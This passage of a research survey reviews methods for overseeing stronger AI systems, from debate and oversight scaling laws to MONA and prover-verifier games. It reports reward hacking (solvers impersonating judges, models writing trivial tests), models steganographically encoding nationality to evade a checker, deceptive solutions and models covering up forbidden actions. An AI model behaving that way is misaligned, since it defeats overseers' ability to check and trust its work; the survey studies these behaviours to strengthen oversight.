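In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A smaller model judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received 0.75 and its critic the remaining 0.25.

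Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with a program that checked the final answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the program. With a critic, accuracy also held near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

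The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length. Against a judge too weak to solve the problems, it often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A tool like the one Khan and colleagues used would have caught the invented quotations.

Kenton and colleagues caution that a gap between people and a superhuman system may cause different failures, because their judge and solver had similar designs and training. The solver began slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it, so the experiment tested a gap in mathematical ability between two related models, not an ability that the judge lacked altogether.

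People may also use debates differently from weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found this difference when it compared the two on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did improve with debate, so the difference may depend on the subject or the models.

### Ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

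Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds from the size of the gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opposing system. Each model receives one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, based on its results against other models. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

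p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues relate both ratings to a model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They assume a rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. The line can be steeper for one role than the other. They fit these lines to their experimental results and use them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

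| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between the answers of two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but its estimate of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

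These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so splitting the gap helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. If equally able models are evenly matched, one stage across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two stages of 200 points both succeed 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two stages both succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. Multiplying assumes that the stages fail independently, which is doubtful when models share mistakes.

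The main simplification is that a single general ability predicts each rating. If a model's abilities are uneven, the real gap may be smaller or larger than predicted. Suppose again that the game favours neither side and the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability, which implies a 9.1% chance of success. If the outcome depends on a subskill where the overseer is only 100 points behind, the chance is 36%. If the overseer is 800 points behind on that subskill, the chance is 1%. Two models with the same general score could also be 400 points apart on the deciding subskill, so a prediction of 50% would be far too high for the model that is weaker on it.

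Backdoor Code shows how a rating can combine different skills. More capable models won more often as attackers because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no better hidden from the overseer, so the models' rising ratings would poorly predict performance on a task that depended on concealment.

Even a separate rating for each game cannot describe every gap in skill. Amateurs can beat the Go program that beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat amateurs, so no single scale can rank all three correctly. The formula also never gives a probability of exactly zero, though an overseer who cannot perceive the deciding cue may do no better than guessing, however skilled in other ways.

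The language models in these experiments probably have similar strengths, so the simplification is more reasonable for them than for a person overseeing a model. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability, and that they produced the hostile behaviour by prompting models to play a part. Their figures are useful for comparing games, but they don't estimate how often real oversight would fail.

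### Combining people and AI

If people and models have different strengths, a team might do better than either alone, even when the model has the higher score. Researchers call this complementarity. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them. The researchers excluded one of the nine question sources from the tests of combined answers because the model scored 98.3% on it, which left little room for improvement.

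On the 952 remaining test questions, the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each was, was right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more correct answers than the model alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. If their mistakes had been independent, that 8.9% would have been 0.311 × 0.499, or 15.5%. The mistakes therefore overlapped more than chance predicts, partly because some of the sources were hard for both.

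The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions a person should decide. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The help mostly led people to adopt good suggestions and did not clearly improve their ability to catch bad ones, which an overseer needs to do.

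The other method had the model split each question into parts and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This helped with some long texts and factual questions, but not with deception. A model that chooses what people see can leave out signs of deception they might have noticed. Given a conversation that included gardening advice, for instance, the model asked people about the advice and not about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

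People and the model showed some signs of different strengths. On one set of deception questions, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one question in 60. The researchers read the answers and found that people tended to catch attempts at manipulation while the model caught technical threats. The participants were not specialists, and specialists might have added more on the hardest questions.

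The room for such gains shrinks as models improve. Suppose a model is better than people at every subskill and answers 98% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while a person answers 80% correctly, and the two make mistakes independently. They will disagree on 21.2% of the questions. The model will be right on 19.6% of all questions and the person on 1.6%, so siding with the person would be a mistake about 92% of the time. Without further evidence, always using the model's answer is the most accurate rule.

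However, those disagreements contain 80% of the model's mistakes. The person's answers are still useful if a slower check, such as an experiment or a formal proof, can settle the disputed questions. A model with uneven abilities may also score 98% overall while people remain better at one important skill, such as recognizing manipulation. Complementarity is therefore most promising where researchers can identify such a skill and send the right cases to people. It is less promising against a system that misleads deliberately, because the system could concentrate its false answers where people are least likely to catch them.

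### Laboratory judges and professional overseers

Unlike most of these judges, a professional overseer such as a doctor or an experienced programmer knows the subject, can consult colleagues, and can order another test when an answer looks doubtful. Time also matters. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three to ten minutes, and might have approved fewer wrong answers with an hour. Professionals may therefore do better than low laboratory scores suggest.

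Other differences make oversight easier in the laboratory than in practice. Khan and colleagues' judges knew that exactly one of two answers was right, and in a debate they always heard an argument for the right one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in practice the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That resembles a consultancy more than a debate, except that most of the answers are probably right. A professional who rarely sees a wrong answer has less reason to look for one, and these experiments did not test how well people stay alert when they review mostly correct answers for months.

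Experiments with judges are better at comparing methods under the same conditions. They can show whether a critic, a verified quotation or a second opinion helps a particular kind of judge with a particular kind of gap. They need a reliable answer key, which usually comes from experts, a computer check or a text withheld from the judge. That makes it hard to study a system that perceives something no expert can. The studies of race and X-rays solved this problem by using patients' records as the answer key, but none of the experiments with judges asked people to oversee a model on such a task.

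## Trials of countermeasures

An overseer can use B-Clean, private tests, ability profiles and internal monitoring to learn more about a model without changing it. Other countermeasures change how the model learns, what it may use, or how much the overseer understands. Each of these requires someone to know something beforehand, such as which cue is misleading, the right answers to a few informative examples, or whether a step in a plan makes sense. That requirement largely determines whether a method can help with a cue or skill beyond human reach.

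### When the overseer can name the cue

Suppose a bird classifier is right on 97% of photographs with the usual background, such as a duck on water, and on 60% of those with an unusual one, such as a duck in a forest. If 95% of the photographs are usual, its average accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.15%.

A second classifier that scores 94% on typical photographs and 90% on unusual ones averages 93.8%, which is lower than the first classifier's average. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it would tend to favour the first classifier, even though that classifier fails on 40% of unusual photographs.

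Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks on a different objective. They sorted the training examples into groups, here the four combinations of bird type and background, and looked for the network settings θ that minimize

max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Counting errors instead of loss, the first classifier scores 40% on its worst group and the second 10%, so this objective prefers the second. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to whichever groups are doing worst.

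The objective did little on its own in two of the three tasks. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves no worst group to correct, but it may still fail on new examples from a small group. The bird data had only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. Large gains came when the researchers also prevented a perfect fit, for example by stopping training early.

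Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that needs less computation. They trained a network on photographs in which the background always matched the bird, and it got only 38.4% right in the group where it did worst. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test photographs with plain grey, it got 94% right. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. They therefore retrained only that layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, which takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

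The table shows accuracy with ordinary training, then with each method. The starting points differ because each team trained its own networks.

| Task (misleading cue) | Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | Worst-group training | 60.0% → 86.0% | 97.3% → 93.2% |
| Bird type | Last-layer retraining | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour (gender) | Worst-group training | 41.1% → 88.3% | 94.8% → 91.8% |
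| Hair colour (gender) | Last-layer retraining | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Language inference (words such as "no") | Worst-group training | 65.7% → 77.7% | 82.5% → 81.4% |
| Language inference (words such as "no") | Last-layer retraining | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |

Average accuracy fell by about one to four points. On the bird dataset, Sagawa and colleagues nearly avoided this loss by replacing early stopping with a strong penalty on large weights. Accuracy was then 84.6% on the worst group and 96.6% on average.

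Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers, and they got better results by retraining on features from every layer (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024). Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 extension that reduces the need for group labels. It gives extra weight to held-out examples according to the network's loss on them, so nobody has to assemble a balanced set.

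Both original methods require someone to name and label the cue, but not to perceive it. A hospital could apply them to race in X-rays if its archive records patients' race, even though radiologists cannot see it in the images. The methods would have missed the inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, which nobody had thought to record. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no cue. Five such cues and two kinds of bird make 64 groups, with an average of about 75 of the 4,795 images in each and far fewer in the rare ones.

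### When nobody has named the cue

If the training photographs show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds fit them equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) suggest learning both rules and choosing between them later in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, or heads, each of which has to fit the labelled training data. Training also pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence on a second, unlabelled set of photographs with more varied backgrounds.

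Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could reverse the other's answers on the second set while using the same feature. Suppose that set has 100 photographs, 25 of each combination of bird and background. A head that goes by the bird and a head that goes by the background agree on 50 of them, and knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's. A background head and its opposite never agree, but each one's answer determines the other's, so the independence requirement rules them out.

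The overseer then labels a few of the photographs that the heads disagree on most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With no unusual combinations in the training data, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, while three other ways of training a pair of models reached 33.4% to 36.0%. DivDis did better with four of these extra labels than last-layer retraining with 128. On tumour images from a hospital not in the labelled data, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five alternatives.

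On the standard hair-colour task, the method reached only 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when researchers used group labels to tune it, but 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

DivDis needs a second set of data in which the cue does not always match the right answer. If every X-ray of a collapsed lung in both sets shows a chest tube, the heads have no useful cases to disagree about. It is also possible that none of the heads learns the right rule. But the overseer needs only the right answers to the cases where the heads disagree and does not have to understand the cue. If a biopsy can provide those answers, DivDis could help even with a cue that no doctor can perceive.

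### Deleting features by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rely on a person's understanding instead of extra labels. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, many of them recognizable to people. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Find the features that most affect a classifier's answers.
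2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

Researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. They found 67 influential features, judged 55 irrelevant to the task and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession.

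| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Chance alone would produce a 50% match with gender, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence, and it did so without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. In principle, the person judging the features does not need to know the cue in advance. In this trial, however, the researchers judged the features themselves, and they had chosen gender as the cue. A stricter trial would use judges who did not know what to look for. The model also had only 70 million parameters, and the autoencoders failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations, so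 judges would miss any cue in that remainder.

Later work has not settled how well SHIFT works in other settings. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports better results with autoencoders specialized for a subject, but it chose features by their measured effect on gender predictions, which requires the labels that SHIFT was designed to avoid. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a benchmark based on SHIFT that scores autoencoders by how much bias disappears when a program deletes the relevant features. At the standard setting of ten deleted features, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders. With many more deletions, the score was negatively correlated with quality on artificial data where the true features were known. Researchers therefore lack a reliable way to tell which autoencoders would make SHIFT work better, although this does not undermine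 the experiment with biographies.

SHIFT is poorly suited to cues that people cannot understand. A person who finds an influential feature but cannot interpret it may not know whether deleting it would remove a shortcut or destroy a valid skill.

### Shortcuts in reasoning

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for the training examples that teach shortcuts. Their method needs a validation set in which every answer follows the true rule. For each training example, it calculates the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. It treats an example as more likely to teach a shortcut if the gradient points in a different direction from the one that would improve the validation answers, or if it comes mainly from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps.

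If A is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and R is the share that comes from the answer, an example's shortcut score is

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and training multiplies the example's influence by e^(−3S). With A = −0.1 and R = 0.8, S is 0.7, and the example keeps about 12% of its influence. The method also alters the gradients of suspicious examples. One of its formulas seems to go too far, because it removes the part that lies along the validation gradient whenever A is below 0.3. If A is 0.2, that part would have helped.

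The researchers trained a model of 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the planted shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. On questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy across the tasks rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. Worst-group training reached 36.0%, and the best alternative reached 54.6%.

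These results are promising but fragile. A separate table in the paper gives 74.2%, not 87.9%, for what appear to be the same settings. The 500 validation examples also give the method a lot of help, and none of the eleven comparison methods simply trained on them. The shortcuts were simple rules that the researchers planted, so the trial does not show whether the method would find an unknown shortcut in a large language model.

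### Teaching a model to decline

When a model describes an image it never received, an overseer can know that the answer should rest on the image without knowing what the model used instead. To teach models to decline in such cases, Ahmed and colleagues show the model each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image of a different kind. The model must answer when it has the right image and decline otherwise. In an earlier stage, they train the link between the model's vision and language parts to match questions with their images.

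The researchers applied the method to ten openly available models, some more than once, for 15 runs in total. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions paired with blank or wrong images as if the image supported an answer. After training, they did so for 3% to 18%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

| Image | Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
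| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, of a different kind | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method works least well when the system receives another patient's scan of the same type, which might be where a hospital needs it most. It also makes the model decline more questions that it should answer. If a hospital asked 10,000 questions and ten of the images arrived blank, the original model would answer about seven of those ten. The trained model would probably answer none of them, but it would wrongly decline about 1,480 of the other questions, compared with 260 for the original model. A program that checks for blank files would catch the same ten with almost no drawbacks.

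The false refusals also varied between runs, from 3.5% to 25.0% for this model. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, they reached 44.3%, and its accuracy on the right images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between false refusals and unsupported answers after training. In one case, making the model less likely to decline cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers to 10.3%.

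The models learned to decline mainly in situations like those they had practised. Models trained with only right and blank images still gave unsupported answers 91.6% of the time when shown wrong images. Training them to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image hardly helped either. An overseer should therefore not assume that a model trained this way will notice a new kind of missing evidence, such as a scan with the crucial area cropped out.

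A model that declines to answer when the image is missing may still rely on cues in the question when an image is present. But the trained model declined more often as the researchers blurred valid images, with the rate rising from 29.2% to 63.0% in one run, so its decision to answer depends partly on what the image shows.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer can judge

Overseers can also try to restrict a model to methods they understand, whatever cues or abilities it has, for example by rewarding individual steps of reasoning instead of the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people rate about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions and trained a model to predict the ratings. When this model chose among many attempted solutions, it picked one with the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained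 only on final answers. The method requires a lot of labour from people who can judge every step.

Rewarding steps does not by itself keep a model within what people understand. In reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. A model can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless but weakens a later check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break that connection. Their method trains a model to choose the action a in situation s with the highest value of

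r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later never affects the reward for the earlier action.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and an overseer checks only that the tests are correct. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, for totals of 1.5 and 1.9. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is only the overseer's 0.9 in both cases, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial tests. If the overseer values thoroughness even slightly, MONA favours the thorough tests.

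Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and poor programs that scored well on them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on thorough tests it had not seen. The researchers had first told the model to program badly, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

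The second experiment involved a cue that an overseer could easily miss. A model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that summary. A second model checked the summary for any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

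The model trained in the ordinary way encoded nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's income and expenses favourably but said the same figures left an English applicant with "very little disposable income". The checker found nothing to penalize. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

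The result depended on approval coming from the overseer's judgement. When the researchers instead calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also does not prevent bad actions that succeed in a single step, so it would not stop a network from recognizing race in an X-ray. The method is for plans whose early moves an overseer can evaluate. These trials had only two steps, except for one in a simple grid world.

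### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

For some tasks, an overseer can check an answer without understanding how the model found it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They first trained the small model to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the large model to write both correct solutions that the small model accepted and incorrect ones that fooled it. They repeated these two stages, and the incorrect solutions from each round made the small model harder to fool in the next.

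The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and strange, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. After the model was trained for checkability, people judged its honest solutions about as well as its original ones, although it now solved many more problems. In a pilot study that the researchers consider flawed, people also became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive solutions, so the same training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

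Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the checkable model's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, whereas their version of the joint training reached 22.3%. They suggest that the joint model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

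The rewritten solution need not describe how the first model found the answer, just as Claude's explanation of carrying the 1 did not describe how it added 36 and 59. This does not matter if the proof is sound. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish explaining a model's reasoning from letting somebody verify its answer. The method therefore suits mathematics and programming, where a superhuman search can produce a proof or program that a weaker overseer can check. It is less useful to a radiologist, because there may be no chain of visible steps from an X-ray to a faint sign of disease.

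The size of the checker also matters. Training worked when the checker had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's training compute. Training became unstable when the checker had a ten-thousandth, and a checker as large as the other model did not become harder to fool. The method requires training problems with known answers.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

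Researchers can try to raise the overseer to the model's level instead of limiting the model. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. They looked for patterns in the program's activations that corresponded to strategic ideas, then kept the ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

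Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions.

Four people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be for others. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The study also had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task. The study is still rare direct evidence that top experts can learn something from a superhuman system's internal knowledge.

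Chess is a favourable case for teaching people what an AI has learned, because a grandmaster can see the whole board and the program can show why a move works by playing on. Even so, AlphaZero's strength comes partly from searching more positions than a person could, which cannot be taught. A cue in an X-ray that people cannot see would be harder to teach than a chess idea, though a tool that made the cue visible might help.

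### Whether to remove a valid skill

Some of these methods can remove useful skills. When Kirichenko and colleagues reduced a network's reliance on backgrounds, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, because the background had helped it identify the object. X-ray networks given only the lungs lost useful evidence from elsewhere in the image. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made it hard for AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, to learn "Move 37", which it played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant.

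Whether to remove a cue depends partly on why it predicts the answer. A model that relies on a hospital's metal token to detect pneumonia will fail at other hospitals. In the loan experiment, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and the reason to exclude it was fairness, a concern that better accuracy does not resolve. However, excluding a faint sign of disease that is reliable in every hospital would harm patients.

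Suppose radiologists detect a disease in 800 of 1,000 patients who have it, an unrestricted model detects it in 900, and a model limited to signs that radiologists can confirm detects it in 830, all with the same number of false alarms. Restricting the model leaves 70 more patients undiagnosed. The restriction lets doctors check the model's reasoning, but a hospital that confirms diagnoses by biopsy can check the unrestricted model's results instead. Medicine already accepts this kind of evidence, as when doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

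Results are a weaker safeguard when conditions change or when the system can influence how people measure success. KataGo's weakness against an unusual attack was not evident from its record in normal play. Farquhar and colleagues point out that Move 37 could be judged by its results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. If a model writes its own tests, a strange strategy might be brilliant or might only exploit the tests, and people could not tell which from the score. The case for restricting a model is therefore strongest where nobody can measure success independently, or where a failure could not be undone.

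In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and better monitoring would be enough. That advice is less convincing now that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

A hospital could also use both models for diagnosis and order a further test when they disagree. The restricted model would give reasons that a radiologist can check, and the unrestricted one would flag patients whose disease neither the radiologist nor the restricted model could detect.
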